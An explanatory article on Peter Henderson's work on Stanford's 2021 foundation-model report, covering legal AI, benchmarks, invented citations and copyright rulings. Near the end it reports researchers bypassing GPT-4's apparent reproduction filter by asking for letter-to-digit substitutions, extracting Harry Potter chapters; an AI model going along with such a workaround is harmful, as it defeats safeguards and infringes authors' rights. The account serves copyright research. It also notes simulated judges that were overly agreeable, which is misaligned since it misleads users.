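# Peter Henderson's part in Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models

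## The 2021 report and the sections Henderson co-wrote

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for an AI model that developers train once on a large amount of text, images or other data and then adapt to many different jobs. These models now run chatbots, search engines and programming tools. More than 100 people at Stanford University published the report in August 2021 and last revised it in July 2022. Peter Henderson, then a student of both law and computer science at Stanford, co-wrote the sections on what foundation models could do for the legal system, on their energy use and carbon emissions, and on how US law applies to them.

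The report grew out of an informal group of Stanford students, faculty and researchers interested in foundation models, who began meeting in March 2021. Some built AI systems, some hoped to use them in medicine or law, and some worried about their ethics and economics. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recall that members kept finding gaps in their understanding of one another's fields, such as how the technology worked or how companies developed it, and that the existing literature filled those gaps only in pieces, so they wrote a fuller account themselves. Percy Liang, a computer science professor, conceived the report's framing and structure, and he and Bommasani led the writing. Drew Hudson made all the figures. The group meanwhile became the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, launched with Liang as director. VentureBeat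 put the center's size at roughly 160 people.

Five months after the first meetings, the authors had about 200 pages in 26 sections. Six sections cover what the models can do, three cover applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven cover the technology, and six cover effects on society, including the sections on the environment and legality. The authors say that much of the text surveys existing work and that its novelty lies in bringing so many disciplines together in one document.

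### What counts as a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that developers can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training generally uses self-supervision, in which the training tasks are derived from the data, so nobody has to label the right answers by hand.

BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, is the simpler of the report's two main examples. In training, a word is hidden in a sentence, as in "I like ___ sprouts", and the model must predict it from the words on either side. Any text can be used this way, so the supply of exercises is nearly endless. Filling gaps is of little use in itself, but a developer can train the model a little further on a modest set of labeled examples, such as reviews marked favorable or unfavorable, to get a system that sorts reviews. A different set of examples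 yields a system that picks out the names of people and companies. Researchers had previously designed a separate system for each task, often a chain of several models, and a lightly adapted foundation model beat these systems by a wide margin on most tasks. On a New York state science exam for eighth-graders, the best system of 2018 scored 73.1%, and an adapted foundation model scored 91.6% a year later. By 2021, Google's search engine, which had four billion users, relied on BERT as one of its signals.

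OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from an even simpler exercise, predicting the next word. It stood out for its size, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. At that scale, users could adapt the model in a new way. They could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with an example or two, and GPT-3 would make a passable attempt at it without further training or any change to its parameters. This ability, which nobody had expected or specifically trained GPT-3 to have, is called in-context learning, and the description that the user types is called a prompt.

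Bommasani and colleagues sum up the importance of foundation models in two words, *emergence* and *homogenization*. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training rather than explicit design, as in-context learning did. Homogenization means that more and more applications rest on the same methods, and lately on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues trace both back to the 1990s, when machine learning let programs infer from examples how to do a task, and one generic algorithm could serve many uses. With deep learning, after about 2010, the features a program uses also came out of training, and one network design could serve many uses. With foundation models, applications share the trained model itself. By 2021 nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of others. Any improvement or flaw in one of those models carries over to everything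 built on it, and flaws are also hard to predict because the models' abilities emerged without a design. The legal and environmental questions that Henderson worked on start from this arrangement, in which one firm trains a model at great expense and many others use it without having taken part in the training.

The report defines "foundation model" loosely. According to the section on the philosophy of understanding, the term has no precise technical definition and is an informal label for a large and changing family of models, whose one shared trait is self-supervision. In the introduction, self-supervision is usual but not required. Henderson and his co-authors on law added their own working definition in a footnote: any self-supervised, pretrained model that adapts quickly to new contexts with little supervised learning. Their emphasis on needing few labeled examples suits law, where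 people qualified to label them may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. None of these definitions sets a minimum size or amount of computation. That did little harm in a survey, but legislators who later took up the idea had to choose a cutoff.

### The choice of name

The authors rejected several names already in use and gave their reasons. They considered "language model" too narrow. Most of the famous examples in 2021 worked on language, but researchers were applying similar methods to images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules, and OpenAI's CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text. The authors count all large language models as foundation models, along with some models that have nothing to do with language.

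Bommasani and colleagues thought "pretrained model", which describes a stage in how a model is made, captured part of the technical side but would not convey to people outside machine learning how far research and deployment had shifted. Bommasani and Liang (2021) gave a further reason in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, the Stanford center's October 2021 reply to its critics. They objected that "pretrained" suggests that everything important happens after pretraining. Alex Tamkin, who wrote the section on training, avoided the word "pretraining" for a similar reason, to keep the emphasis on the foundation model itself.

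The name "general-purpose model" came closer, since it conveys, as the authors acknowledged, that one model can serve many tasks. They objected that it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished and needs to be adapted. This is the least convincing of their reasons. The objection fits BERT, which does little until someone trains it further. But GPT-3 could already attempt many tasks from a prompt alone, and if typing a prompt counts as adaptation, then "unfinished" means little more than that the model needs a prompt. The European Union later wrote "general-purpose AI model" into law for much the same kind of system.

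After rejecting the existing terms, the center considered many new ones, including "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". Bommasani and Liang describe several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, with input from everyone at the center. "Foundation" won because a foundation comes first, is of no use alone, and has to carry whatever others build on it. They also preferred it to "foundational", which they thought implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI, a claim they do not make. They add that the name was not everyone's favorite, even within the center.

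### The objection to "foundation"

Critics immediately objected to the new name, many of them at the center's workshop that August. Tech Brew (2021) reported that some thought it gave large language models a clean slate, or more credit than they had earned. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, said that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name". The timing strengthened the objection, because a widely read paper had set out the dangers of large language models in March 2021, and people could fail to connect such criticism with the new term.

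Bommasani and Liang conceded that the history and criticism attached to the old name could fade or even disappear. They answered that the new name makes the criticism more serious, since a defect matters more in something that thousands of products depend on. They also repeated that the class is wider than language models. That is true of the definition, but Whittaker was right about practice in 2021, when, as they acknowledged, the most prominent examples were still large language models.

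Critics mainly objected that a foundation is supposed to be sound, and that there was little reason to think these models were. Much of the argument was about grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A model trained on text learns that "The sandwich contains peanut" probably continues with "butter and jelly", but it doesn't learn from this what a sandwich or jelly is. Bommasani and Liang quote Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, who said that AI also needs perception, action in a physical world, commonsense physics, a grasp of other minds, and language grounded in that world. Malik also wrote an extended commentary on the report, as did Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both long-standing skeptics of AI that relies on learning from data alone.

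Bommasani and Liang agreed with Malik that grounding is important but denied that foundation models must lack it. CLIP learned from images and text, and MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. These early efforts showed that training on text alone was common at the time but not part of the definition of a foundation model. Leading models now routinely take in images, so this part of the objection is much weaker.

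Soundness is a broader question than grounding. Before critics raised it, the report had already conceded that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not", and called this a critical problem for researchers, companies and policymakers. Bommasani and Liang argued similarly in their reply that foundations are not good by default, that people naturally speak of shaky ones, and that the existing models were shaky in significant ways. This reading fits the definition, but it is less persuasive as a defense of the word, because "foundation" was also chosen for its connotations of stability, safety and reliable bedrock. Those connotations were meant as a reminder to builders, but a reader who meets the term without the definition can easily take them as a description of existing models.

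### Who gets credit for what

Each section opens with the names of the people who wrote it. Henderson is the first of seven names on the law section, followed by Lucia Zheng, Jenny Hong, Neel Guha, Mark Krass, Julian Nyarko and Daniel E. Ho. He is first of three on the environment section and second of five on the legality section.

The report doesn't explain what the order of names within a section means. On the title page, Bommasani is first and Liang last, with a mark for equal contribution, and everyone between them except Hudson, who is second, is in alphabetical order. Henderson's place there, between Tatsunori Hashimoto and John Hewitt, therefore doesn't reflect how much he contributed. The seven names on the law section are not in alphabetical order, so somebody chose their order. In computer science the first name usually belongs to the person who did the most work, so it is reasonable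 to suppose that Henderson led the writing on law and on the environment, though this is an inference from custom.

According to the report's statement of contributions, many discussions ran across sections, so the contributors to a given section were generally a broader group than the people named on it. Henderson may therefore have shaped sections that don't name him. The statement also includes a warning that not all the authors hold all the views in the report, so a passage on, say, the ethics of scale can't be treated as Henderson's opinion.

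The introduction, where the term "foundation model" first appears, has no byline of its own, and the credits don't attribute any particular part of it to Henderson. If he took part in the tournament over the name, he did so as one member of a large center. On the report's web page, Bommasani and colleagues ask anyone who cites a single section to cite the whole report and add the section number. A scholar who follows that rule when citing the law section, which Henderson co-wrote, will write "Bommasani et al., 2021, §3.2", and Henderson's name will not appear.

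Henderson's training closely fits the three subjects. In *Peter Henderson*, a Stanford University profile from his student years, he describes studying jointly for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, with Dan Jurafsky, a specialist in computational linguistics, as his doctoral advisor. He was also a fellow at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) and helped run a law school project that gave free legal help in domestic violence cases. Before Stanford, he earned a master's degree at McGill University and worked at Amazon as a software engineer and applied scientist. He listed using AI to make governments more efficient and fair as one of his research goals. He had also worked on measuring the energy use of machine learning before the report appeared, which explains why a law student headed a section on carbon emissions.

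Henderson has since completed both degrees. According to Princeton University's *Peter Henderson*, he is now an assistant professor there, with appointments in computer science, the School of Public and International Affairs and the Center for Information Technology Policy. Stanford also lists him as a visiting professor at its law school.

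## Whether foundation models can do legal work

Henderson and his six co-authors on law began with a shortage of legal help. The United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers, but about 86% of low-income Americans with civil legal problems reported inadequate help or none in 2017, according to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid. People accused of crimes have a right to a lawyer, but in 2007, 73% of county public defender offices gave their attorneys more cases than the recommended maximum. Bommasani and colleagues argue that foundation models could make legal services cheaper, better and available to more people.

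Henderson and his coauthors expected foundation models to do legal work that earlier software could not, because these models can work with few labeled examples, which are expensive to produce in law. Some legal documents are also too sensitive for offices to share with each other, which limits how many examples each office has. A legal aid office that could never afford to build its own system might still be able to adapt a foundation model.

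The weak step in this argument is from cheaper tools to wider access, because it is unclear who would benefit if costs fell. Large firms can adapt models too, and Henderson and his co-authors saw that these firms might have an advantage. Few disputes end in a published opinion, so the best records of ordinary cases may sit in the biggest firms' files, and models trained on those files could concentrate power further.

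The 2021 report proposed uses across the legal system. In civil law, a model could read a person's plain description of a problem and identify the legal issues before any lawyer is involved. In criminal law, it could remove wording that reveals a suspect's race from police reports, so that prosecutors decide on charges without that information. In public law, it could help ordinary people improve their comments on proposed regulations, as an earlier system had done at the US Department of Transportation. The report expressed much more caution about using models to score how risky a defendant is, because of the potential for bias.

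### Drafting a brief

None of those uses requires a model to argue a case. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" considers a harder test, writing a legal brief, which is the written argument that a party submits to a judge before a hearing. An attorney would supply the documents and a rough idea of the desired outcome, and the model would write the rest. It would have to handle long texts, since a brief to the Supreme Court can run to 15,000 words and a trial record can be longer. It would have to find the relevant earlier decisions and know which of them later courts had overruled, including any overruled after its training ended. It would then have to apply the rules to the facts. It would also have to avoid inventing anything, because courts can punish attorneys for false statements.

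"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" tested GPT-3 on a small piece of this work. Parties to a contract sometimes agree in advance what one will pay the other for a breach, a sum called liquidated damages. US courts generally enforce such a clause unless the sum is so high that it punishes rather than compensates. When asked whether these clauses are enforceable, GPT-3 correctly answered that they generally are, unless the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable. The next prompt described a contract for a Toyota Corolla that required the seller to pay the buyer $1 million if the car was late, which it was. GPT-3 awarded the buyer the full $1 million, on the grounds that the buyer had lost that much.

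GPT-3 may have given that answer because it failed to use the rule, which the question did not repeat, or because it failed to recognize that a million dollars is far too much for a late Corolla. The third prompt ruled out both explanations because it included the rule and the fact that the sum was exorbitant, so GPT-3 only had to put the two together. It awarded the money again, on the grounds that the sum wasn't exorbitant because the parties had set it themselves.

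The exchange shows the difference between recalling a rule and applying it. Many documents state the rule on liquidated damages in similar words, so a model trained to predict text can reproduce it. Probably no document covers this particular contract, so the model has to work out the answer. But three prompts to one model only illustrate the failure. The report doesn't give how often GPT-3 repeated the mistake, whether other wordings helped, or how it did with other rules. A correct answer about the Corolla from a newer model would also not be enough to show that it can reason about law.

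The other evidence, from tax law, is stronger. In 2020 Nils Holzenberger and colleagues built a test in which a system must calculate how much tax someone owes from US tax code rules and a description of the person's situation. Experts wrote the rules by hand as a program in Prolog, a language for logical deduction, and the program was right every time. BERT could not reliably work out and apply the rules, even after extra training on legal text. The program's perfect score shows that the questions had definite answers, so vague law doesn't explain BERT's failure. But hand-coding isn't a general solution. It takes experts, and it suits rules like one that replaces $600 with $750 for certain unmarried people, but not terms like "exorbitant" that can't be written as a number.

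Henderson and his co-authors concluded that the models of 2021 probably could not write briefs or do legal reasoning, but that both were "within the future realm of possibilities". They gave no date or standard of quality, so almost any progress would confirm their prediction.

### Short questions and full assignments

Models now answer short legal questions well. Lawyers and AI researchers, including Henderson and three of his co-authors on the law section, built LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on October 1, 2026, with 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points of it. Experts have also preferred AI answers to those of their peers in contract law, where GPT-3 had failed. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a Stanford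 Law study in which 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

Henderson has warned against reading too much into test scores. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and many people took this to mean that AI would soon replace lawyers. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, gave several reasons for doubt. One is contamination, where a model may have seen the test questions in training. On a site for programming contests, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before its training cutoff and none of ten recent ones. Small changes to a prompt can also shift results, and reordering its examples can change accuracy by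 double-digit percentage points. Their most important objection is that the bar exam overemphasizes knowledge of legal subjects, which is what language models are best at, and neglects the practical skills that lawyers use with clients.

Kapoor and colleagues also argued that the legal tasks that would change the profession most are the hardest to evaluate. It is easy to check whether a program has sorted a request for help into the right area of law, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how to write a filing. Predicting how a court will rule is harder still, since the text of a case may leave out much of what decides it. The 2021 law section had suggested predicting outcomes from briefs so that attorneys could improve the briefs. By 2024 a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions had found that only 12 did. Many of the others gave the model the text of the judgment,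 which contains the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues preferred narrow uses, such as a Social Security Administration program that flags a denial of benefits when the decision fails to address one of the applicant's medical claims.

Some of this criticism is weaker now. The Stanford professors judged full written answers, not multiple-choice responses, and several newer tests use unpublished questions. But answering set questions is still a small part of a lawyer's job. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a benchmark in May 2026 to test more of that job. LegalBench and similar tests measure short pieces of reasoning, as LawNext (2026) explains, while Harvey's gives a model the kind of assignment a firm would give a junior lawyer. Vals AI (2026) runs the benchmark on a held-out set of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes another private set,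 of 120 tasks, on which a model gets credit only if its work meets every grading criterion.

*Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models of May 2026 fully completed less than 10% of more than 1,200 tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and the work was probably better than this figure suggests, because a task counted as complete only if the model met every criterion. The tasks have about 75,000 criteria in total, or roughly 60 each. If a model's errors were independent, it would complete only about 5% of the tasks by meeting each criterion 95% of the time, and about 55% by meeting each one 99% of the time. A model could therefore score below 10% with drafts that are mostly right, although a lawyer would still have to find the mistakes.

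Harvey has also tested models on writing briefs, which comes closest to the test that Henderson and his co-authors set. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. So models can now draft a brief, as the 2021 authors thought possible, but they still fall short at knowing which law is in force and using it to the client's advantage, which were two of the original demands.

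### Invented citations

The law section's warning about false statements proved accurate. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of such incidents in April 2025 and had found 2,334 by late November 2026. Penalties can be heavy. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California attorney who cited fictitious cases in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge removed the attorney from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

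The problem seems to be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of about 19%. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter when it was just over half finished. He largely credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". The count doesn't show how common the problem is, because it includes only fabrications that a court noticed and Charlotin found, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. Other errors are also harder to spot than invented cases, which anyone can look up. A real case cited for something it never held looks normal until someone reads it.

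Hicks notes that most of the people in these cases represented themselves, although more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers. This complicates the hope of wider access, because people without lawyers are the ones the 2021 authors most wanted to help and the least able to check a model's answer. Free legal explanations may also be of limited use to them. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a November 2026 test of 23 models, which met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services and did better at explaining the law.

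### Henderson's later tools

At Princeton, Henderson has worked on several of the uses that the law section proposed. One was predicting a judge's questions to help lawyers prepare for a hearing. Lawyers who can afford it rehearse in moot courts, sometimes before retired judges, while others practice alone. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), including Henderson and Lucia Zheng, who also co-wrote the law section, tested whether AI could stand in for Supreme Court justices. They took 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024, gave each model the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had it generate what that justice would say.

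People who compared the simulated questions with the real ones often found the simulated ones more realistic. The best simulator had a win rate of 55.6%, and the actual justices 41.1%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the models better than justices, because justices spend some of their turns on procedure, while the models nearly always ask about the argument. To see whether the questions would prepare an advocate, the researchers generated 27 responses to each opening statement, three for each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues that came up in the real argument. When a question had to cover every part of an issue to count, the best simulator covered 41%.

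The models were also too agreeable. In one test, the advocate conceded the case and began arguing for the other side, and the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. That is a serious fault in a practice partner, although the best models caught more than 80% of planted errors for seven of ten kinds of faulty reasoning. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the leading ones. None of the researchers or annotators had argued before an appeals court. The researchers also did not test whether practicing with the simulator makes anyone a better advocate.

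Henderson's group also asked public defenders what they wanted from AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who had experience of public defense. The researchers had expected legal research to be the main use, but many interviewees said that research and writing were a fairly small part of their work and that they usually started from old motions. Sixteen of the 17 wanted help with evidence, such as hours of body-camera video and recorded phone calls. One wanted to find the moment when a warehouse door opens without watching six hours of footage. The law section had mentioned sorting evidence, but its central test was writing a brief, which was not where these lawyers most needed help.

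Most of the attorneys interviewed had not used AI professionally. Their main concern was the risk of exposing a client's secrets, but they also cited cost, office rules and unreliable answers. Cheaper models would remove only the cost obstacle. The sample is small, and the researchers struggled to recruit participants even after approaching more than 150 attorneys, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

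The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender had similar problems when it tried AI. Experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems, including invented citations and missed legal nuances. The office also considered a search of all state and federal case law but worried that it would turn up overruled decisions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the search tool that the office and Henderson's group built instead. It covers 2,896 of the office's own appeal briefs and some internal guidance, which defenders already trusted. The AI finds and summarizes passages but doesn't write new arguments or citations. Defenders rated some of the passages and judged about two-thirds of those to be relevant.

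Even search proved difficult. The researchers made a public test from 170 of the defenders' queries, and the best of eight ready-made models returned 37.08% of the relevant passages in its first five results. One defender searched for "reverse 404(b)", a way for the defense to use another person's past acts as evidence of that person's guilt. The tool returned only passages on the ordinary rule 404(b), which prosecutors typically use against defendants.

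Extra training on two existing legal search datasets, one based on bar exam questions, made the results worse. Stammbach and colleagues did better with artificial examples modeled on the defenders' searches. Combined with a step that first analyzes each query as a lawyer would, these examples raised a small model's score from 27.40% to 36.26%, close to that of a much larger model. The result supports the 2021 argument that a little expert labeling can help a lot, since the defenders had rated fewer than a thousand passages. But the training examples have to resemble the work the model will do, and those in many legal datasets do not.

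The group also helped with a free public search tool. Free Law Project (2025), the nonprofit behind the case-law site CourtListener, launched search by meaning for software developers in November 2025 and added it to the website in May 2026. Gao (2026) explains in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* that a model turns every court opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, does the same with the user's query, and returns the closest matches. A search for "tenant evicted for having a dog" can find a case about a landlord who removed a renter for breaking a pet policy. Gao thanks Henderson and his Princeton colleague Dominik Stammbach, among others, but doesn't specify what they contributed.

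Free Law Project lets anyone download the numbers for its case law, which partly addresses the 2021 worry about data held by large firms and unavailable to others, though only for published opinions. The search doesn't establish whether a decision is still good law. Commercial services have tracked that for paying subscribers for decades. Free Law Project is still building a free alternative and is testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

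## Copyright, liability and ownership of what models produce

Neel Guha, Henderson and three co-authors wrote the 2021 report's section on legality. They asked whether copyright law allows training a model on protected text, who is liable when a model causes harm, and what protection the law gives to a model's output. They wrote only about three pages, and for most issues they named the relevant law and left the outcome open. The copyright question affects legal search tools because some legal text is copyrighted. Free Law Project can build on court opinions because nobody holds the copyright in them. Ross Intelligence, a startup that competed with the research service Westlaw, also used Westlaw's own summaries of opinions, and in September 2026 it lost the first copyright case over AI training to reach a US appeals court.

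### Collecting the data

Developers get much of their training text by scraping, or automatically copying web pages. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and in 2021 courts disagreed about whether this covered scraping that a website had forbidden. The Supreme Court had just narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate had not broken it because he was entitled to use the database. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the Act probably doesn't cover public pages that anyone can view without a password. That case concerned hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. A trial judge later found that hiQ had still breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so scrapers of public pages now face more legal risk from contract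 and copyright law than from the Act.

Guha, Henderson and their co-authors also expected privacy law to cause trouble. Illinois lets people sue over the improper collection of face scans and voiceprints, and that law has proved effective. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people whose photos Clearview AI had scraped a stake in the company. California lets people demand that a business delete their data, and the 2021 authors asked whether developers would have to remove it from trained models too. That is hard to do. Henderson, Li and colleagues explained in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) that methods for making a model forget a single example were still at an early stage, and that retraining without it could be extremely expensive.

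### The argument that training is fair use

Copyright has become the most expensive of these disputes. Developers rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. In 2021 Guha, Henderson and their co-authors reported that some scholars thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether courts see training as transformative. A transformative use adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and does not substitute for the original.

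Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Bryan Casey had argued in 2020 that training a model on copyrighted works is transformative and probably lawful. Transformativeness tends to matter most in fair use cases. Courts have also allowed companies to copy entire works as a step toward a different product, as when a game maker copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In their argument, a developer likewise copies books so that a model can learn patterns from them, and the model is not a book and doesn't replace one.

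Each step is open to challenge. Transformativeness doesn't settle a case by itself, and the Supreme Court made it harder to show in 2023. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The portrait was based on a photograph by someone who also licensed pictures to magazines. The Court held that a new style or meaning was not enough when the two works served much the same commercial purpose.

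The comparison with Sega's games depends on what the finished product does. Henderson and colleagues, including Lemley, thought the argument worked much better for a model that recommends books than for one that writes them. A writing model can produce text close to its sources, and its output may sell in the same market.

The claim that a model doesn't replace books is the most disputed. A model could harm novelists by producing thousands of cheap novels, even if none copied a sentence from theirs. Henderson and colleagues wrote that only harm from infringement counts, not competition from work that doesn't infringe. They presented this as existing law, but judges have since disagreed about it. The 2021 definition also obscures this dispute by requiring that a transformative use not substitute for the original, which means nobody can call training transformative without first answering the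 question about market harm.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was highly transformative. He dismissed the concern that it would lead to competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* mentions in its account of a dispute over lawyers' fees.

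Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for different reasons. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative and said the 13 authors who sued therefore needed to win decisively on market harm, but had no evidence of it. Chhabria criticized Alsup for dismissing the danger that AI could flood the market, and thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. Some of the plaintiffs, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, asked him in June 2026 to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

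The prediction that Guha, Henderson and their co-authors relayed in 2021 was therefore only partly right. Both judges found training transformative, but Anthropic still faced an enormous bill because of where it got the books, and Meta might have lost to a better-prepared opponent. The US Copyright Office had taken a position close to Chhabria's in a May 2025 report. It expected some training to be fair use and some not, and accepted that large volumes of competing work could count as market harm. The report doesn't bind courts, and neither trial judge's ruling binds other judges.

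The appeals court ruling against Ross carries more weight, though it concerns a different kind of AI. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Ross used training material based on headnotes to teach its search engine to match lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. Users saw the opinions but not the headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who had earlier left much of the case to a jury, changed his mind in February 2025 and found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. Ross appealed, calling its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025).

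The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, disagreed, calling the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The judges accepted that training was an intermediate step, but the finished product did the same job as Westlaw for the same customers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had also argued that Ross copied after being refused a license and sold its product as a cheaper replacement. Thomson Reuters claimed harm to Westlaw subscriptions and to the new market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*.

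Lemley and Casey had thought that fair use was most likely to protect systems that don't generate content, and Ross's search engine was such a system. Ross lost because the search engine competed with the source of its training data. This fits Henderson and colleagues' earlier caveat that the fair use argument works best when the model serves a different market.

Copyright owners hope to use the ruling against chatbots. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon. The comparison with the Westlaw case is stronger for a company that trains on a publisher's reference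 work and sells answers to the same readers than for a chatbot that learned from novels among much else, because the chatbot does not directly replace any one novel.

Some critics think the court should never have reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the judges applied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows an opinion is a natural candidate for this rule. The judges answered that an editor's choice of which point to summarize and which facts to include is creative enough for copyright.

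### When a model repeats its training text

In 2021, Guha, Henderson and their co-authors asked whether developers may copy books to train a model. They did not ask what happens if the model then reproduces those books for its users. Henderson and colleagues addressed that question in 2023. They reviewed earlier copyright cases on text, code and images, then tested how much copyrighted work existing models would reproduce.

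For text, they prompted many models with random passages from a collection of books, the openings of bestsellers, and variations on the title and author of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss. Most models copied little, but several produced the first page or two of a Harry Potter book, and OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, reproduced the Dr. Seuss story word for word. These tests used a setting that makes output less random, and more attempts with other settings might have produced more copying.

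Prompts the researchers wrote by hand produced much more text. ChatGPT reproduced the whole Dr. Seuss story in two exchanges, and the first three pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* before it began to paraphrase. GPT-4 stopped after a few words of Harry Potter, perhaps because of a filter. When the researchers told it to replace every "a" with a 4 and every "o" with a 0, it produced the first three and a half chapters. They suspected that the risk would grow as models improved, unless developers acted to prevent it.

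The results for code were more reassuring. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's Codex the first lines of functions from the Linux operating system. Less than 1% of the answers overlapped with the original by more than 20%, but the average overlap among those was more than 45%. Copyright also protects code less strongly than stories, because it doesn't cover purely functional parts.

Copying doesn't have to be exact to infringe. In 2020 an appeals court found that *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a Star Trek version of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, was not fair use, although the two texts score only 0.04 on a scale of word overlap where 1 is identical. A filter that looks for matching words would let the book through, and might also block a lawful quotation or parody.

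Henderson and colleagues therefore considered four kinds of technical protection and found weaknesses in each:

- Filtering can remove protected or duplicate works before training, or block copied text before users see it. But there may not be enough free material to train a strong model, and the number trick shows how easily users can get around a simple output filter.
- Instance attribution estimates which training examples influenced an answer, so that a developer can credit them or block answers that lean too heavily on one. The available methods were costly or inaccurate for large models.
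- Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model. In the standard version, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε means less memorization but a worse model. The guarantee also weakens if the data contains the same song lyrics many times, since each copy counts as a separate example.
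- Learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who reward obedience will favor a model that recites Harry Potter on request. Developers could instead show them the closest protected text and ask them to flag answers that resemble it too much.

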